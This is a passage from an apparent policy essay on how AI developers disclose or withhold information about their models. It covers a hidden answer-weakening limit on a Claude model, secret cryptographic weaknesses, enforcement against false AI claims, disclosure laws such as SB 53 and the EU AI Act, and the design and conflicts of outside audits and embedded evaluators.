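Some attacks are easy to prove without trusting anyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the attack on HAWK ran within hours on a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and check that it recovered the keys. Subtler results, such as the faster attack on AES, may need a computer-checked proof, and human experts must then confirm that it proves the right claim.

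For an attack of the first kind, a developer could even keep the method secret and demonstrate the attack by recovering a key that an outsider had created. But the demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack were practical to carry out. The assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public may mean that the attack isn't practical. In that case, outsiders may have to choose between trusting an agency and waiting for publication.

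### How the two cases compare

| | Fable 5's hidden limit | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| What developers disclosed | The policy, the types of method and an estimate of affected traffic | That weaknesses exist, and which standards are safe |
| What they withheld | Which answers the limit had weakened | The algorithms, the methods and the dates |
| Who lacked that information | Users and most outside evaluators | The public and most organisations that use cryptography |
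| For how long | About two days | Since an undisclosed date, and still withheld on 5 December |
| Who could check | Anthropic, and perhaps testers with special access | The US government and, to some extent, the NCSC |

Secrecy protected different people in the two cases. Withholding an attack on a cipher protects the people who rely on that cipher, even if they don't know the details. The hidden limit did not protect the researchers who got weaker answers, some of whom might have switched to another model if they had known. Anthropic could argue that the hidden limit protected everyone else from a dangerous race, but the visible limit offers much the same protection, as the company accepted when it made the change.

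The two cases also distorted public understanding in different ways. Fable 5's limit caused predictable errors. It made the underlying model look worse at AI research in outside tests, and it led customers who hadn't read the card to expect more help than they would get. In the cryptography case, readers had so little information that they could either overestimate or underestimate the capability.

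The early announcements made this worse. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat" from the new discoveries and quantum computing together. On the same day, it and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented this as a disagreement within the government. The statements are compatible, because a weakness that only a powerful state could exploit is urgent for an agency that must keep secrets for decades but matters little to someone paying a bill online. But few readers could have worked that out from what the agencies published.

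Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged while shares in cybersecurity firms soared. The new discovery was also easy to confuse with Monday's attack on the post-quantum standards. Anyone who thought those standards were broken would have had a reason to delay adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Whitehouse and the companies later clarified that the two findings were unrelated, without giving attackers anything useful.

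### What two cases can't show about frequency

These cases can't show how often developers hide limits on their models or keep discoveries to themselves, because both came to light through the companies' own disclosures. A developer that weakened its model's answers and told nobody would be missing from any such collection, however common the practice was. Both cases involve Anthropic, which may mean that it conceals more than its competitors or that it publishes more about what it conceals.

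Users sometimes notice changes that a developer hasn't announced. Goldman mentions that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that worsened its performance. Those changes affected people who used the tool every day and could compare it with its earlier performance. Users can't make that comparison when a narrow limit has been present since a model's first day.

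If Anthropic had left the paragraph about Fable 5 out of its card, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the limit by sampling ordinary use. The limit affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had about a 26% chance of including even one affected request. Someone would then still have had to recognise that the answer was worse than the model could produce.

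## Enforcement, disclosure laws and outside audits

Regulators who can obtain a company's internal messages can find things that outside testing would miss. American regulators have punished several companies for their claims about AI. Almost all of these cases involved false statements, although the law also treats some true statements as deceptive. Newer laws require AI developers to publish safety information, but developers still choose much of what to include. Outside auditors could look for what a developer has left out, if they have enough access and are free to publish their findings.

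### Punishing false claims

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. According to the SEC (2024), the investment adviser Delphia claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed, but it had no such AI. Another adviser, Global Predictions, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

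*The First Real Test*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, compares these cases with older ones such as Theranos, which told investors its own device could run a broad range of blood tests when it processed most samples on other manufacturers' machines. In both the older and newer cases, a company claims its technology can do something that it can't do, or that hidden workers or someone else's equipment are doing. In one AI case, the former head of the advertising firm Kubient pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. According to the SEC, Kubient had told investors that its fraud-detection software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, when it had analysed no real data.

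In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app's AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. The government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty. In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel described this as the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial. Earlier defendants mostly settled, so courts have had little chance to decide what the law covers.

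The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims. Its case against Workado most closely resembles the dictation company example. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The National Law Review quotes the FTC's finding that independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53%, about the same as a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. Workado had also said that it developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries to suit ordinary users, so the case involved this claim as well as the unqualified percentage. The FTC approved a final order in 2025 that bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

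The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims about fairness and surveillance. Its case list includes IntelliVision, which claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case in which a media company and two partners advertised an AI service that targeted people based on conversations their devices had overheard. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

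Penalties are often small. A court order set an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business opportunities based on conversational AI. CFO Dive reports that the FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay, and that the operators will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total. They are also banned from selling business opportunities, which may hurt them more.

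The FTC has become more selective since the Trump administration told it to drop cases that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, because the earlier complaint had not shown that Rytr itself deceived anyone. DiResta concludes that the FTC now avoids restricting AI tools for their possible misuse but still pursues false claims about what they can do.

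State attorneys general can also police deceptive practices, and companies can sue competitors for false advertising, as the law firm Debevoise noted in May 2026. Competitors may be especially useful because they know which tests a product should have passed and can often afford to run them. Private lawsuits by investors over AI rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to a count cited by Quinn Emanuel. That count covers lawsuits filed, whether or not fraud was proved, and a case against an AI company does not always concern its AI. In the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), for example, the alleged misstatements were about revenue, valuation and customer demand.

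None of the companies in these enforcement cases develops leading general-purpose models, but this doesn't show that the leading developers are more honest. It is much harder to prove that a developer published a working model's good results and withheld the bad ones than to prove that a product had no AI or that people in a call centre did its work. The law also may not forbid such selective publication.

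### When a true statement is deceptive

American securities law distinguishes silence from half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over a pure omission under one of the main anti-fraud rules, but can sue if the omission makes a statement misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The omitted fact must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

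The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is the best official example of an AI half-truth. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto had also hired workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, to read transcripts of orders and type them in. These workers entered every order in the first version based on Presto's own technology, and about 70% in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023. On a plain reading of "non-intervention", the rate should have been 0% for the first version and about 30% for the second.

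Presto's executives knew that the term could mislead. One warned colleagues that the company was advertising an accuracy above 95% without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC found that reporting the rate without qualification created a false impression. It also objected that Presto had for almost a year described another company's speech technology as its own.

But even in this case, Presto repeatedly made a false claim in official filings, that its product eliminated human order taking, so the case doesn't show that the SEC would have acted over the percentage alone. The SEC relied on a law that covers careless half-truths as well as deliberate ones, so it didn't have to prove that Presto intended to deceive. Presto had raised about $65 million in two offerings during the period. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's poor finances and cooperation, according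 to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025).

Consumer law takes a similar approach. Since 1983, the FTC has defined deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement applying that definition to companies that steer an AI system's answers for undisclosed purposes. DiResta explains that a company may deceive users if it understates how often errors occur or designs the system to pursue goals they wouldn't expect, but that a wrong answer isn't deceptive in itself. The company can avoid deceiving users about the design by disclosing it, but only if the disclosure is conspicuous enough to change what they expect, which rules out fine print.

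Under that standard, a paragraph in a 319-page system card would probably not have been enough to disclose the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. But the statement was only a proposal, and lawyers could dispute what a person asking for help with AI research reasonably expects.

EU consumer law is more explicit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers with correct information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive them and to affect what they buy. A company also breaks the rules if it omits material information that the average consumer needs to make a decision, or hides it in unclear language. The dictation company's 94% figure might well fail this test if it sold the program to consumers. A hospital is a business, though, so it would have to rely on a separate directive on misleading advertising, which covers deceptive presentation but has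 no equivalent rule on omissions.

These laws protect investors and buyers, but a patient whose notes contain the wrong dose may be neither. Somebody also has to discover the missing fact before a court can decide whether it was material. Presto's case was unusually easy to prove because its executives had described the problem in writing. Investigators would find no such messages at a developer that never breaks down its results by type of recording.

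### What the disclosure laws require

Laws written for AI developers don't wait for a misleading statement. They require developers to publish certain information or give it to regulators.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must disclose | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Which tests to run and how much detail to publish |
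| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | A public summary of training data, and technical documents for regulators | Whether the public sees the test results |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic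 risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law holds a large developer to the framework that the developer itself wrote and doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a company that promises less has fewer obligations. It also doesn't cover most of what ordinary users want to know. For example, a program that gets the dose wrong in four notes out of ten is dangerous, but the law doesn't class that as a catastrophic risk.

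SB 53's rule on redaction is better designed. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing. Milgrom's theory of disclosure requires this knowledge, which ordinary system cards rarely provide.

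SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also exempt more models than lawmakers expected. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If he counted operations as the statute does, including those used for later fine-tuning, the law did not require a report with most of those releases. Anthropic published system cards anyway, but another developer could choose not to.

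New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. The act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more subjects, but it sends most of the information to regulators. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation, including test results, that the EU's AI Office can request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties to test them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,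 whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each of the most powerful models. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. Developers are also expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what this means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

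There is little official evidence yet of how well developers comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. California's first yearly summary of reported safety incidents isn't due until 2027 and will combine the incidents and omit names.

### What outside auditors would do

An auditor could see information that a developer has good reason not to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust, because many details about safety are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge developers' practices against outside standards. The experts would examine the developer's whole organisation, including models used only internally.

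Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge one system. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more non-public information and a wider view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

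They also want audit findings to expire, because a change to a model or its filters can make a correct finding misleading within days. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change.

The leading developers moved some way towards this in September 2026, when their chief executives promised to host "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluation group METR were working in its offices with its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI said the arrangement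 fulfilled a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

These promises are themselves trust cues, and readers may credit a developer for them before any evaluator has published a finding. Brookings makes the essential point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop may still lack the time to run a test, the skill to design one or the right to publish the result. Apollo Research, which does this work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

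### Checking claims or producing evidence

Advocates of outside evaluation disagree about what evaluators should do first. Apollo Research proposes that they try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued a few days earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that starting there is premature. Writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, she argues that developers' claims are too vague to verify, that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

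Cotra proposes that evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could interpret the evidence themselves. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that this has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code.

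Cotra's objection is weaker for claims about what a product can do, because anyone with the recordings can check a figure as precise as 94% accuracy. But an auditor who checked only the dictation company's claim would confirm it, because the figure is correct. The auditor would have to ask a question the company had not answered in public to find the 58% accuracy on ward recordings. An audit limited to a developer's own claims can catch false ones but tends to miss selective disclosure.

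Corporate reporting offers a rule for deciding what a developer should have mentioned. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses draft recommendations from the Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope. The recommendations aim to help companies identify material information about AI for their financial, sustainability and other public reports. In formal reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. By that standard, the dictation company would have to give hospitals the ward figure and couldn't bury it in an appendix.

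Allison-Hope and Wallace add that companies should report on a regular schedule, using the same methods and categories each year. Readers could then spot some omissions, such as a score that a developer published for one model but not for the next. Meta left a similar gap when it published no technical report for Llama 4.

The company usually decides what is material, which weakens the rule. What counts as material also depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest that benchmark scores may help customers but will mean little to investors or policymakers. Their work focuses largely on investors, who may care more about a lawsuit than about a product's error rate on a hospital ward. Materiality works better in financial reporting partly because auditors and courts can overrule a company's judgement.

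### Which failures each remedy would catch

The remedies can be compared by how they address four kinds of failure: false claims, omitted results, results that outsiders can't check, and hidden limits on what a model will do.

| Remedy | False claim | Omitted result | Uncheckable result | Hidden limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws against deception | Yes, if someone investigates | Only if it makes a statement misleading | Partly, since US advertisers must hold evidence | Possibly, under the FTC's proposal |
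| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, about catastrophic risk | Only on the topics they list | Rarely | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if regulators ask for the documents | Partly, for regulators | Partly, for regulators | Only if the documents reveal it |
| Audit of the developer's claims | Yes | Rarely | Yes, for the auditor | Only if it contradicts a claim |
| Wider audit with internal access | Yes | Yes, within its scope | Yes, for the auditor | Yes, if it covers the released product |
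| Publishing the evidence | Often | Partly | Yes, for expert readers | Only if someone looks for it |
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | No | Yes, if the company judges it material | No | Only if the company judges it material |

These judgements are based on how each remedy is designed, and nobody has tested most of them. The clearest gap is in the column for omitted results, where only the wider audit would reliably find a result the developer did not intend to mention, because only that auditor could read the list of tests the developer had run. That list would also show how many private versions the developer had tried on a leaderboard before choosing one to release.

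A hidden limit is harder to audit, because an auditor would need both the released product's settings and an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Testing an unrestricted copy before release is often the best way to find dangerous abilities, but evaluators who test only that copy would measure the model's ability correctly and miss the limit that customers face.

Developers could also combine disclosure with outside audits without much extra effort. They could publish some details for readers to check and have an outside auditor check and vouch for the details they withhold, as the STREAM standard allows.

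### Objections to outside audits

According to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government document from 2024, giving outsiders access carries much the same risks to trade secrets, security and privacy as publication does, and researchers risk lawsuits for breaking a company's terms of service. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). A developer that runs the evaluator's test on its own computers may see every question.

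Having evaluators work inside the developer's offices solves part of this problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that embedded evaluators can examine more while the developer keeps stronger control over security. But the developer can also use that control to limit what the evaluators report. Anthropic kept the right to require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Redaction is reasonable for a working attack on a safeguard, but less so for a result that is merely embarrassing. Readers can't tell which kind of finding a developer has removed unless someone independent describes the redaction, as SB 53 requires developers to do when they redact their own documents.

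Such audits are expensive, mostly because few people can do them. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If four developers each hosted four teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 96 evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to wait before moving from the industry to auditing or back, which would protect their independence but make them harder to recruit. Large developers can afford these audits more easily than small ones. For a program like the dictation company's, a single outside test on ward recordings would be far cheaper and would answer the main question.

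The most serious objection is that developers choose their auditors and often pay them. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, demands that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the developer. These conditions would rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but evaluators would still want the developer to invite them back.

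Even honest audits can mislead readers if a developer chooses which report to publish after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each auditor independently has a 70% chance of finding it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it quietly hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Publishing the best of several test scores misleads readers in the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for auditors, along with a public body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. The AI Evaluator Forum suggests that developers use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would let readers benefit from the extra auditors.

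Many of the people who make these proposals would gain from them. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models for developers. Their stake doesn't make the proposals wrong, since people who do evaluations know what access the work requires, but it is a reason to prefer rules, such as Cotra's, that let outsiders check the auditors.

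An audit can also lead people to trust a system without reading what the audit found. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that companies already use AI evaluations for marketing while presenting them as a governance tool, and that the companies selling AI help design them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report on the growing use of outside evaluators by Anthropic and OpenAI, Huo (2026) found many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Someone who reads only that "independent experts audited this model" would not learn about any of these concerns.

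The four levels of assurance are meant to prevent this confusion, but they could add to it. A developer at the lowest level could truthfully advertise an independent audit, and few customers would know that the auditors had relied heavily on what the company told them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and level, but this helps only people who open the report. It would be fair to expect developers to include the level and date in any advertisement that mentions an audit, in type as large as the claim.
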